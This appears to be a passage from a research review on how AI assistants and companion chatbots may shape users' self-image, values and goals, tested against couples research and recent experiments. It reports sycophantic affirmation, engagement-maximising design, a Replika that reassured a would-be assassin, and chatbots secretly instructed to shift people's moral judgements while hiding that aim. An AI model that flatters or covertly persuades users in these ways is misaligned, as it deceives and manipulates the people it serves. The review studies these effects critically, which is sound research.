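People answering the questionnaire for this model decide for themselves which of their attributes are positive. Its statements include "My positive attributes have decreased" and "My bad habits have diminished." If the clerk becomes franker, she will report expansion, though her husband might describe the same change as adulteration.

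Letting people judge their own changes respects their values, but it has the same weakness as the movement scale, because a partner can change the standards people judge by. If the clerk's husband persuades her that wanting to look after people is naive, she will describe losing that wish as pruning, though in January she would have called it contraction.

She also can't rely on feeling that she is still herself. In research by Bartels, of the University of Chicago, people saw improvements as more compatible with remaining the same person than changes for the worse. Once she sees her new outlook as an improvement, it may not feel like a break with who she was.

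Other people's standards don't settle the question either, because those standards vary. Joo et al. (2021) point out that East Asian societies tend toward an interdependent idea of the self, in which a mature person adapts to relationships and puts harmony first. Someone with this view may think it wise to change for a spouse, while someone who thinks a self should stay consistent may see the same change as weak.

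### What the equivalents might be in an assistant

Users' accounts of talking to AI don't always fit one of these kinds. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant had become more confident and more eager for company, but couldn't say whether that came from "the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give" or from working through psychological difficulties. "Affirmation" here means something like praise, which would be enhancement. Another participant used a companion to put feelings about identity and ethics into words, and came to understand their own views more clearly. That could be verification or expansion, depending on whether they already held those views.

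An assistant can also write in the user's voice, as a husband rarely does for his wife. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) studied cognitive reframing, a therapeutic technique for seeing a distressing thought differently. The AI wrote the new version in the participant's voice but added perspectives of its own. Some participants saw the result as a reflection of their own thinking, some as another self or one they aspired to, and some as the words of a separate social actor. The clerk knows when an opinion is her husband's, but a user who takes an AI's sentence for their own thinking could mistake Pygmalion influence for verification.

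*The Intercepted Self (2025)* raises a different possibility, that AI companions built to keep people engaged may draw out desires their users would not otherwise have formed. The argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, but it does show that an AI system could remake someone without following anyone's idea of a good person, since a commercial aim such as longer conversations might be enough.

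The closest description of contraction is an illustrative example in the guide that Sharma and colleagues used to rate conversations with an assistant. In the example, a user writing in a journal notices that they are really addressing the assistant and can no longer find their own voice.

The right-hand column below contains hypotheses. Evidence on sycophancy is relevant to enhancement, and evidence on convergence is relevant to Pygmalion influence, but neither directly tests these distinctions.

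| Kind of influence or change | Hypothesis: what it would look like with an assistant |
|---|---|
| Affirmation | The assistant recalls that the clerk wants to speak up to doctors and helps her rehearse a difficult conversation |
| Disaffirmation | It answers every question about nursing with reasons to stay in payroll |
| Enhancement | It calls her a born carer after reading two messages about her father |
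| Verification | It accepts her description of herself as squeamish and plans around it |
| Pygmalion influence | It steers her toward qualities that its training or its developer's aims favour, such as being agreeable, whether or not she wants them |
| Expansion | She learns to read medical information and comes to see herself as someone who can |
| Contraction | She stops thinking of herself as a good writer because the assistant writes all her letters |
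| Pruning | She practises making decisions with it and stops seeing herself as indecisive |
| Adulteration | She comes to see herself as someone who can't decide anything without asking it |

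## Does research on couples apply to an AI assistant?

Rusbult and colleagues attribute a spouse's strong influence to conditions that apply unevenly to an assistant. The table also includes knowledge of the clerk's ideals, because affirming them deliberately requires knowing them.

| Condition | The clerk's husband | Her assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent contact | Every day, for years | Met, if she keeps using it |
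| Influence in many parts of life | At home, at the hospital, over the bills | Partly met: any topic, but mostly in conversation |
| Mutual dependence | Each has to live with the other's choices | Not met: she may rely on it, but it doesn't rely on her |
| Knowledge of her ideals | From what she says and from living with her | Partly met: only from what she tells it |
| Care for her | He minds how her life turns out | Doubtful, though she may feel cared for |

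### Contact and range

*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) compares chatbots with a standard definition of a close relationship, in which influence is strong, diverse, frequent and long-lasting. Most of its evidence comes from companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or lover. In one survey, 19 users of the companion app Replika talked to it for an average of two to three hours a day. In another, 92 users of companion chatbots had been in the relationship for an average of about six months.

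These people are enthusiasts. When researchers had newcomers try Replika for two weeks, their conversations shortened from about 20 minutes on the first day to about 10 from the third day on. A general assistant may retain users better, because a clerk who uses it for spreadsheets will already have it open at the end of a bad day.

Smith and colleagues also doubted that a chatbot could build on a shared past with its user, because Replika users complained that they had to remind it of their names. That objection is much weaker now that many assistants store details from earlier conversations.

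Users discuss a wide range of topics with an AI. In one survey of 66 Replika users, nearly all listed several, including current events, sex and mental health. But a couple also eat together, do chores and raise children. These shared activities matter because behavioural affirmation often happens on the spot, as when the clerk's husband stands back and lets her question the doctors. An assistant can help her rehearse the questions, but it won't be in the room when she asks them.

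### Dependence in one direction

Smith and colleagues see the lack of mutuality as the greatest difference between a relationship with a chatbot and one with a person. A user can change what a chatbot says to them, but not the underlying language model. The chatbot has no tangible needs and makes only superficial requests, so its users don't get the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for one.

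If the clerk becomes a nurse, her husband will have to put up with night shifts and a smaller income. They might agree that she will wait a year while they save, and that he will cook during her placements. By bargaining with him, she would learn what he has to give up for her plan, and perhaps that she is more stubborn than she thought. The assistant has nothing to bargain for, so she could settle the whole plan with it in an evening without learning any of this.

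The evidence for this loss is indirect. Smith and colleagues cite research on relationships between people, which found that making a sacrifice for a partner brought positive emotions and that people who supported others had lower mortality. They acknowledge that nobody has documented whether using a chatbot makes people worse at relationships. Someone who also has a husband, a mother and colleagues will get plenty of practice compromising with them.

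An assistant can influence its user even though their dependence isn't mutual. In the couples theory, mutual dependence matters partly because it creates opportunities for influence, and an assistant has those opportunities whenever the clerk comes back to it. But it lacks her husband's stake in the result, which gives him a reason to think hard before he encourages her.

### Knowing someone's ideals

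Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants told a chatbot secrets as intimate as those told to a person. Some Replika users said they had told it things they had never told anyone. If the clerk is embarrassed to admit at home that she wants to be a nurse, her assistant may have more information about her ideal self than her husband does.

The assistant will probably have less information about her actual self. *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* (Leuenberger, 2026) points out that an AI companion has only what the user chooses to share. It can't watch how they behave or ask anyone who knows them, so it is badly placed to correct self-deception. The assistant has a good description of the person the clerk wants to become, but it has to take her word for what she is like now. When she writes that she is awkward with strangers, it hasn't seen her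 put new staff at ease.

### Care, and the feeling of being cared for

Rusbult and colleagues report that affirmation leads people to believe that their partner understands them, approves of them and cares about them. That belief builds trust and commitment. The belief could have these effects even if it were mistaken, and chatbots are good at producing it. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues review, raters judged AI-written responses to personal experiences more compassionate than responses written by trained crisis-line workers. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that sycophantic AI reliably made people feel understood and validated, feelings they associated more with friends and family than with AI.

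In another experiment, however, people spent 20 minutes with a human face to face, a human online or a Replika chatbot. The chatbot conversations were the most positive in tone, but participants found the humans more likeable and more responsive. Smith and colleagues suggest that attention means more when it comes from someone who could have given it to somebody else.

A partner who actually cares also provides more than the feeling of being cared for. A husband who cares about his wife may tell her that she is about to make a mistake, even if it leads to an argument. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, one participant felt that the companion had helped a lot but didn't know whether its answer was right or just what they wanted to hear. Whether or not an assistant cares about its user, developers could train it to give unwelcome advice when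 the user needs it, which is part of what a caring partner does.

### Who helps to write the story

An assistant that falls short as a partner could still affect how people see themselves. Smith and colleagues argue that chatbots can help people grow by letting them explore new interests and identities without fear of judgement. One Replika user with social anxiety reported doing things that had once seemed too frightening. But users' excitement often fades as the chatbot becomes predictable.

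Leuenberger sees similar opportunities. Conversation with an assistant is always about the user, so it can prompt reflection much as a diary does. It also lets people try out versions of themselves. For example, the clerk could play a ward sister who contradicts a consultant and see whether she likes being that person.

The same agreeableness can distort a user's self-image. Someone who treats a friend cruelly will see what they have done when the friend gets angry or leaves, but an AI companion that stays pleasant lets them go on thinking they behaved well. Leuenberger reasons from how companies design these products rather than from measurements of users, and expects the effects to vary with how deeply a person gets involved.

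Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, describes how this might work in an ordinary conversation. People form stories about who they are partly by telling them to others, who question some parts and confirm the rest. Osler's sister, for example, would accept a story about Osler being a bossy older sister, but would question one about Osler being a quiet older sister. Most people don't believe that a chatbot is conscious, yet many talk to it as if it were another person, which Osler calls a "quasi-other". Unlike a diary, a chatbot can reply with an interpretation that the user might not have reached alone, such as that they were brave to have an awkward conversation at work.

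Osler worries that people may give the chatbot too much authority over their story, because they think it is impartial when it has absorbed the biases of its training data. Osler also worries about the opposite, that people may keep too much control. By choosing what to reveal and how to ask, they can get a chatbot to confirm almost anything, and mistake its agreement for a second opinion. Osler's extreme case is a man who was arrested in 2021 over a plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II and later diagnosed with psychosis. He believed he was a highly trained assassin, and his Replika "girlfriend" reassured him about his abilities.

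In milder cases the two problems could reinforce each other. Suppose the clerk tells the assistant how grateful her father was, but leaves out that she had to sit down when the nurse changed his dressing. The assistant concludes that she is a natural carer. She may accept this conclusion as if the assistant had seen all the evidence, even though it saw only what she chose to tell it.

### Telling people that it is an AI

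If people feel close to a partner only when they believe it is human, telling them it is an AI should prevent closeness. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues tested this with 492 students in Germany in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026). Participants spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to set questions with a partner they had not met. The partner's answers came either from real students or from PaLM 2, a Google language model playing fictional students. Participants then showed how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant greater closeness.

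In the part of the study about labels, everyone discussed personal subjects such as their most treasured memory. Those who believed their partner was human rated closeness at 4.17 on average, and those who believed it was an AI rated it at 3.72. Both groups read the same sets of answers, so the label caused the difference. People who thought they were writing to an AI also wrote roughly 8% less, but even they felt about a point closer by the end than at the start.

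When participants thought every partner was human, the AI's answers on personal subjects made them feel closer to their partner than the students' answers did (4.48 against 3.85), apparently because the AI disclosed more about its invented life. The test of whether the partner's label changed the AI's advantage was not statistically significant, so the data don't establish the claim in the paper's title that this happens only when the AI is labeled as human.

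The researchers had collected all the answers in advance, so no partner responded to what a participant wrote. An assistant that does respond might create more closeness, and PaLM 2 is now an old model. Even so, closeness after 15 minutes is very different from a marriage.

### Is the user only talking to themselves?

A sceptic could object that research on couples doesn't apply because a user opens an assistant, gets what she wants and closes it, as she would with a calculator. Researchers who build such systems disagree about what they are building. *AI-Mediated Self* found that they most often treat AI as a partner that supports the self, but also often as a tool separate from the self or as a mirror.

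The more troubling possibility is that an AI assistant mirrors its user. *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025), a study of people in romantic relationships with AI, concludes that both the relationship and the AI's apparent autonomy stem from the user's perception. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, analysed 22,374 online discussions about Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and describe its users as both performers and directors. Some chatbots also copy the user's personality. Smith and colleagues mention AutoPal, which becomes more extraverted when a user claims to be an extravert. In the couples research, the partners who helped most tended to have qualities that the person still lacked. A chatbot that copied the clerk as she is now would lack those qualities too.

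The reply is that influence needs only cues that a person can perceive and respond to. In Rusbult and colleagues' theory, a partner can affirm someone without meaning to. Experiments on persuasion also support the reply. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference.

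Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. At least 98% knew it was an AI, with or without a label. Support for the policy still rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among those who saw no label and 13.1 among those who did. The researchers had assigned the chatbot's position, so participants were not just hearing their own views repeated. A user who writes a companion's personality and steers every scene may come much closer to hearing only their own views.

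However, cues alone are not quite enough. A third group in the same experiment also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. People's beliefs about why something is being said evidently matter, as they do in a marriage. The clerk would discount her husband's praise of her present job if she knew he was worried about the mortgage.

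These studies measured policy opinions after a single message or a short conversation, so experiments on how people describe themselves are a more direct test. For now, the couples research offers distinctions and predictions to test with users of AI assistants. Its correlations come from people who share a life, and there is no good reason to expect the same figures for assistants and their users.

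### Scale, owners and updates

AI assistants differ from human partners in three ways that have no real equivalent in the couples studies, one of which is scale. A husband influences one wife, and across many marriages cautious husbands offset bold ones. Smith and colleagues report 660 million users for XiaoIce, a companion chatbot developed by Microsoft. If a model used that widely is slightly biased toward advising people to leave safe jobs, it may push a great many of them in that direction.

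Another difference is that a company with its own interests trains the assistant. Microsoft measured XiaoIce's success by the average number of exchanges in each session, which rose from 5 in the first version to 23 in the sixth. A company with that target gains if the clerk keeps discussing nursing every night, whether or not she ever applies. Her husband has interests too, but she knows roughly what they are and can argue with him about them.

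The assistant's character can also change suddenly. In 2023 the company behind Replika temporarily removed erotic role-play, and some users no longer recognised their companions. Negative posts on Reddit increased and stayed higher for almost a month. In a survey, users who felt that their companion had become someone else reported more grief and worse mental health. A smaller change could matter to someone making a decision. If an update made the clerk's assistant more cautious, she might conclude that her chances of becoming a nurse had fallen.

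## Do short conversations change how people see themselves and what they value?

In an experiment by Li and colleagues, participants chatted with GPT-4o about their own lives for about nine minutes, and afterwards described themselves slightly more as the model describes itself. Two other experiments found that conversations with chatbots shifted people's values or moral judgements. The changes varied a good deal in size and duration, and some have explanations other than the chatbot's influence.

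### Moving toward the chatbot's personality

Li and colleagues recruited 110 US adults online, of whom 92 finished. Each participant rated how well 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100. Twelve traits were flattering, such as cheerful and loyal, and eight were unflattering, such as selfish and cranky. The researchers chose these traits because earlier work suggested they could change in a short interaction, so the results may not apply to more stable parts of the self-concept.

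They then randomly assigned half the participants to discuss personal topics, such as an accomplishment they were proud of or what they would do if money were no object. The other half discussed impersonal topics, such as why cats are popular on the internet. Everyone talked to the same model for 5 to 15 minutes. Its brief instructions gave it no particular personality. Afterwards, participants rated themselves on the same traits again.

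To measure GPT-4o's own traits, the researchers had it rate itself on the same scale 100 times and averaged the answers. They then added up the gaps between each participant's ratings and the model's:

distance = Σ |participant's rating − model's rating|

The sum is over the 20 traits, each rated from 0 to 1. Alignment is the distance before the chat minus the distance after it. GPT-4o's score for enthusiasm was about 0.8. If the payroll clerk rated her enthusiasm at 0.5 before the chat and 0.6 afterwards, the gap between her rating and GPT-4o's would shrink from 0.3 to 0.2, which would add 0.1 to her alignment.

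| Topic | Distance before | Distance after | Average fall per trait, on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 4.19 | 3.83 | 1.8 points |
| Impersonal | 4.55 | 4.38 | 0.8 points |

The fall was statistically significant only in the personal group, and it was significantly larger there than in the other group. Researchers often express such changes as d, the average change divided by a standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation of participants' distances from the model gives a d of 0.22 for the personal group and 0.09 for the other. Li and colleagues also report a d of 0.51 for all participants together, which is much larger because it divides by the standard deviation of the changes instead.

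Longer conversations correlated with more alignment (r = .25). But participants could stop at any point after five minutes and ten turns, so people who liked the chatbot may have talked for longer and changed more. In the personal group, 33 of the 46 participants said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

Participants who moved closer to the model also enjoyed the conversation more. Li and colleagues propose that becoming more like the model helps people judge its traits accurately, which makes them feel that they and the model share thoughts, and that people enjoy this feeling. But the researchers took all these measurements after the chat, so it is uncertain which came first. An enjoyable chat could equally have put people in a good mood, which would probably lead them to rate themselves as less cranky.

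### The same effect between two people

Li and colleagues modelled their experiment on a study of human conversations by Welker, Wheatley and colleagues (2024), *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations*. People in groups of four talked in pairs, and partners tended to see themselves more similarly afterwards. The more two partners' self-views aligned, the more they enjoyed the conversation and wanted to interact again. The effect depended on both partners changing how they saw themselves. Li and colleagues treated GPT-4o's personality as fixed, so they measured change only in the users' self-views.

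Izuma and Kakinuma (2025), in *Not only self-views but also any ratings converge without conversations*, objected that the study of human pairs had no comparison group that skipped the conversations. People answer a questionnaire less erratically when they have recently filled it in, and this alone can make them look more alike. Suppose two friends both see themselves as about 70 out of 100 for patience. The first time, one puts the slider at 60 and the other at 80. The second time, they choose 68 and 72. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 4, though neither friend's view of herself has changed.

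Izuma and Kakinuma showed this with simulated people whose self-views never changed. They also ran two online studies in which participants rated 60 traits several times and did arithmetic in between. Participants rated themselves on the traits in one study and rated how positive each trait was in the other. Both kinds of rating converged, although the participants hadn't talked to anyone.

In *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma* (2025), Welker, Wheatley and Meyer added a comparison group of 64 people who rated themselves twice, at least a day apart, without a conversation in between. Their self-ratings converged too, so the objection was partly right. But the ratings of people who had talked converged more, by 0.28 standard deviations after one conversation and 0.54 across all their conversations. The researchers recruited the comparison group later instead of assigning people at random, so the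 two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, conversation between people seems to bring their self-views closer together, though by less than the original study suggested.

### Other explanations for the chatbot's effect

The chatbot experiment has a better comparison, because Li and colleagues assigned the topics at random and both groups rated themselves twice. Less erratic answering and regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones, should therefore have affected both groups about equally. These two effects could explain the whole fall in the impersonal group and nearly half of the fall in the personal group. The remaining difference between the groups is about one point per trait on a 100-point scale.

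The evidence that users became more alike is weaker. In the personal group, the average distance between two participants fell by about 5%, from 5.32 to 5.07. Li and colleagues didn't compare this with the impersonal group, and the distance would also fall if participants just answered less erratically. They also tested 1,035 pairs as if the pairs were independent, although the same 46 people made up all of them, so the result looks more certain than it is.

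A drift toward flattering answers is harder to rule out, because GPT-4o described itself in very flattering terms. The averages below are converted to a 0–100 scale and are not split by topic.

| Trait | GPT-4o | Participants before | Participants after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 80 | 61 | 66 |
| Cranky | 13 | 32 | 26 |
| Stingy | 10 | 35 | 29 |
| Loyal | 81 | 85 | 83 |
| Generous | 65 | 71 | 71 |

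On most traits, moving toward GPT-4o's score also meant rating oneself more favourably. Of the 20 average ratings, 16 moved toward the model's score, 16 moved in the flattering direction, and 14 did both. The two directions differed only for generous, organised, affectionate and loyal, on which participants had started out above GPT-4o. Ratings for affectionate and loyal fell toward the model's, while those for generous and organised rose slightly, away from it. None of the four moved by more than two points, so these averages can't show whether the model's influence or a tendency toward flattering self-ratings better explains the changes.

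If people present themselves better the second time they are asked, both groups should have done so. But the personal topics may have had their own effect, because someone who has just described an accomplishment they are proud of or what they are most grateful for will probably feel better about themselves, whether they told a chatbot, a friend or a diary. The chatbot may also have praised them. The researchers found that only 13 of 1,919 turns explicitly mentioned any of the 20 traits, but a chatbot can tell someone they did wonderfully without naming a trait. Either effect would be enhancement and would have little to do with the chatbot's personality.

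Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some users a gloomy or reserved chatbot and checking whether those users come to see themselves as gloomier or more reserved. Li and colleagues suggest this test for future work. Researchers could also have another group write about the same topics alone.

The researchers measured self-concept only once after the chat and describe the changes as short-term shifts, so the experiment doesn't show that the changes last. They also didn't ask participants who they wanted to become, so it's unknown whether the changes brought anyone closer to their ideal self.

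### Measuring value priorities

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied value priorities instead of personality traits. They used a later version of Schwartz's theory, which arranges 19 values in a circle divided into four groups. Neighboring values are compatible and people tend to hold them together, while pursuing one value tends to get in the way of those on the opposite side.

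| Group | What people in it care about | Opposite group | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence, novelty, pleasure | Conservation | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | Openness to change | Social |
| Self-transcendence | The welfare of others and the wider world | Self-enhancement | Social |

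"Self-enhancement" is Schwartz's name for pursuing one's own success and status. It is unrelated to enhancement by a partner.

The questionnaire for this theory is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). It contains 57 short descriptions of people, and respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Rahman and colleagues divided it into three sets of 19 so that they could measure priorities three times without repeating a question. They first tested the sets on 100 other people and found that each gave much the same results as the full questionnaire for the four groups.

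Their main score was the balance between personal and social focus:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Each name stands for a person's average rating of the descriptions in that group, and each multiplier is the number of descriptions in the group. Suppose the clerk averages 4.3 for openness, 3.6 for self-enhancement, 4.1 for conservation and 4.7 for self-transcendence. The first half of the formula comes to 4.0 and the second to 4.4, so her score is −0.4, slightly on the social side. If she tended to rate everything a point higher, both halves would rise by a point and her score would stay the same.

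### A thinking partner that gives no advice

Rahman and colleagues gave 200 US adults three real dilemmas posted on Reddit. One poster was deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city, but his partner liked where they lived. Another wanted to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third had agreed to rent a home two hours away, but his family relied on his money and on his care for a younger sibling. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the poster, then answered one set of the value questions.

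AI was involved only in the second dilemma. The researchers randomly assigned 150 participants to discuss it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers instructed the models to help people reason without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed text that a language model had compiled from the same three models' responses, and couldn't reply to it.

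Both groups received AI-written text in the same interface, so the researchers could estimate what the live exchange added. If the comparison group had received no help, any difference could have come from reading a summary of the dilemma, knowing that an AI wrote it or having a conversation. However, the comparison doesn't measure any shift in values caused by reading AI-written text, because both groups read it. The conversations also took participants nearly four minutes longer, so extra time to think may have contributed to the difference.

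People who talked to ChatGPT moved 0.43 points further toward personal focus than the readers did (d = 0.51). The difference was 0.38 points for Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (d = 0.37). The ChatGPT difference is equivalent to a person rating three of the seven personal descriptions one point higher. Most of the change came from self-enhancement, as participants gave more weight to success and status. Their raw ratings of self-transcendence hardly fell, so they didn't report caring much less about others.

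The alternative explanations for the personality experiment's results are less plausible here. No question appeared twice, and wanting to look good is unlikely to make people say they care more about power. Random assignment also makes regression to the mean an unlikely explanation for the difference between the groups.

The difference had almost disappeared by the end of the third dilemma, which participants handled without AI in about six minutes. The three chat groups then scored between 0.06 points below the readers and 0.08 above them, and none of these differences was significant. The chat groups' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points. The readers' score had risen by 0.11, which accounts for roughly a third of the narrowing.

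Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models moved people toward personal focus because the models' output reflects the priorities of wealthy Western societies. That is plausible, but they didn't measure which values the models emphasised in these conversations. Another possible explanation is that in every dilemma, the poster's own ambitions competed with the claims of a partner or family, and anyone who spends longer on the poster's problem may come to take those ambitions more seriously.

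The conversations also affected participants' advice, which resembled their own chat more than another person's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. Although participants' values shifted in a common way, neither their advice nor the direction of their value priorities became detectably more alike. By the third dilemma, however, people in the chat groups differed less in how pronounced their priorities were. The researchers didn't score which course of action the advice favoured, so it isn't clear whether the shift in values changed what anyone recommended.

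Participants' opinions of the assistant were a poor guide to how much it influenced them. They rated it on seven measures, including response quality, likeability, intelligence and trust. Together, these ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far participants shifted, which was not statistically significant.

### A chatbot told to persuade

The change seemed to last much longer when researchers instructed a chatbot to cause it. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral they found eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants rated each situation again after a five-minute chat. For four of the situations, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the rating, by arguing for leniency if the first rating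 was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight situations once more.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
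| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

There are fewer people in the second row because many participants gave no first rating below 5.

The chatbot nearly always argued toward the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean would also move ratings that way. To check for this, Teng and colleagues took the situations paired with an unrelated chat and separated those people had first rated above 5 from those they had rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly right after the chat, so regression doesn't explain the immediate effect.

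The two-week result is less certain. By then, ratings had also fallen for the unrelated-chat situations that started above 5, even though no chatbot had argued about them, so some of the leniency at two weeks would probably have appeared anyway. The researchers point out that the persuaded ratings held steady over those two weeks. A more direct test would compare the change from first to last rating in the persuaded situations with the same change in unrelated-chat situations that started equally high.

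Participants rated the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that made small talk. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them, but these ratings are only indirect evidence, because a person can notice that someone is trying to change their mind and still like them.

The two experiments differed in what they measured as well as in whether the chatbot was trying to persuade, so they don't establish that trying to persuade makes a chatbot's influence last. Rahman and colleagues asked about broad priorities, with new questions each time. Teng and colleagues asked participants to judge particular cases and repeated those cases two weeks later, when participants may have remembered the chatbot's arguments or their own last answer. The change in judgments didn't carry over reliably even to a closely related question, how severely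 the person in each case should be punished. A participant can become more forgiving of one manager who promotes a relative without changing how much they value fairness. To test whether the instruction to persuade makes influence last, researchers would need to use the same dilemmas for chatbots with and without that instruction, and measure the same values on the same dates.

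## What happens when an assistant writes a person's goals?

In an experiment with 470 US adults, a language model wrote better-formed goals than people wrote for themselves, but people given the model's goals cared less about them and acted on fewer of them. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues ran the experiment around New Year, when many people make plans anyway (*Optimized but Unowned*, 2026).

### What makes a goal good

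Most advice on writing goals draws on goal-setting theory, which the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed. According to the theory, specific and challenging goals improve performance by directing people's attention and effort and helping them persist, provided people are committed to the goal and able to reach it. Under the popular SMART checklist, goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. The checklist mostly concerns how a goal is worded, so a goal can meet its criteria without mattering much to the person who has it.

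Chi and colleagues use three other terms for how a goal relates to the person:

- Psychological ownership is the feeling that a goal is "mine". It grows when people control the goal, put something of themselves into it and know it well.
- Autonomous motivation means acting because one wants to, without outside pressure.
- Self-concordance is the fit between a goal and someone's lasting interests and values.

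The payroll clerk's assistant might write her this goal: "By 30 June, I will volunteer on a hospital ward for forty hours and apply to two nursing schools." The goal is SMART, and it is self-concordant because she wants to look after people. But she didn't choose the forty hours or the two schools, so she may not feel that the goal is hers. If she turns up at the ward only because the assistant will ask about it on Sunday, her motivation isn't autonomous. A resolution in her own words to "get better at mornings" could feel entirely hers but be vague and have little to do with her values.

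### Writing goals and receiving them

Participants first answered questions about their self-efficacy, meaning how capable they generally felt of doing what they set out to do. They then wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including where their time had gone and what they had found rewarding or frustrating.

Next, the researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. One group read a paragraph about SMART goals and wrote three of their own, each 30 to 50 words long. For the other group, GPT-5.2 turned each person's reflection into three SMART goals in the first person. Participants in this group could not change the goals and had to retype them word for word, which kept the amount of typing similar between the groups.

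Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored all the goals against the SMART criteria. Human raters scored 90 of the goals, and their scores largely agreed with the model's (r = .86). Participants rated everything else in the table themselves, on scales from 1 to 7. The last column gives the gap in standard deviations (d).

| Measure | Own goals | Model's goals | Size of the gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART quality (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26 |
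| Ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence of reaching the goal | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 | 0.15 (not significant) |

People were less confident about the model's goals, even though they rated them as easier. The researchers had expected people to be at least as confident about them, since clear goals tend to look attainable.

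Two weeks later, 332 participants came back, in similar proportions from both groups. People who had written their own goals remembered them more accurately, even though the model's goals contained more numbers and deadlines that could have aided memory. Among people with their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken a concrete step toward at least two of the three, compared with 46.6% of people with the model's goals. Average ownership of the model's goals was 4.23, about the same as at the start. Two weeks may be too short for ownership to grow, because someone who aspires to a new way of life can take years to learn to value it.

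Chi and colleagues present this as an effect of authorship, but the model also chose the goals, and it knew little about the person beyond one short reflection. If the clerk had written mostly about her father's illness, the model might have proposed a weekly family dinner and nothing about nursing. The "importance" rating measured whether a goal "reflects what I truly want", and the large gap in that rating suggests that the model often chose goals people didn't especially want. Those goals might have fared badly even if people had written them down themselves.

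The measure of action may also favour people's own goals. Some participants probably wrote down things they were already doing. Vague goals are easier to act on, since any walk counts as acting on "getting fitter". The experiment also can't show whether the model's goals were better than no goals, because every participant either received or wrote some.

### Does ownership explain the difference?

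Chi and colleagues argue that people were less motivated because they didn't feel that the model's goals were theirs. They tested this with mediation analysis, which divides the difference between two groups into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that doesn't:

total difference = indirect effect + direct effect

indirect effect = a × b

Participants reported about 2.0 points less ownership of the model's goals. The researchers put the indirect effect on commitment through ownership at −1.29 for someone with average self-efficacy. This implies that, among people in the same group, commitment rises by roughly 0.6 points with each extra point of ownership. The total difference in commitment was −1.52, so ownership accounts for about 85% of it. Ownership accounts for similar or larger shares of the gaps in importance and confidence, while SMART quality accounts for none of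 these gaps.

Ownership explains less of the effect on what people did, about 32%. The margin of error for this indirect effect ran from 0.02, barely above zero, to 0.81.

The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the experiment establishes that receiving the model's goals lowered ownership. It doesn't establish that lower ownership then reduced commitment or action, because they couldn't randomize ownership itself. A goal that doesn't suit someone will probably feel less like theirs and get less of their effort. Chi and colleagues call the causal direction "unambiguous" because people rated ownership two weeks before they reported what they had done. That order rules out the possibility that acting on the goals had raised the earlier ratings, but a poor fit could still have lowered both ownership and action.

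The finding that ownership explains nearly all the difference in commitment is weaker than it looks, because participants rated ownership and commitment in the same session and the questions are close in meaning. Someone who disliked their goals would have given low ratings on both. The finding that quality explains none of the difference is also weak. Nearly all the model's goals had very high SMART scores, so there was little variation in quality to compare with commitment.

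Chi and colleagues also suggest that goal-setting theory implicitly assumes people set their own goals, but the early research doesn't support this. In *Goal Setting and Task Performance*, Locke, Shaw and Latham reviewed studies from 1969 to 1980 and found that researchers had typically assigned the goals. Assigned goals improved performance under certain conditions, one of which was that people accepted them. An employee can accept a sales target from her manager without feeling that it is hers. Participants in the New Year experiment could not turn a goal down, so many may never have accepted the model's goals.

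### People who doubt themselves

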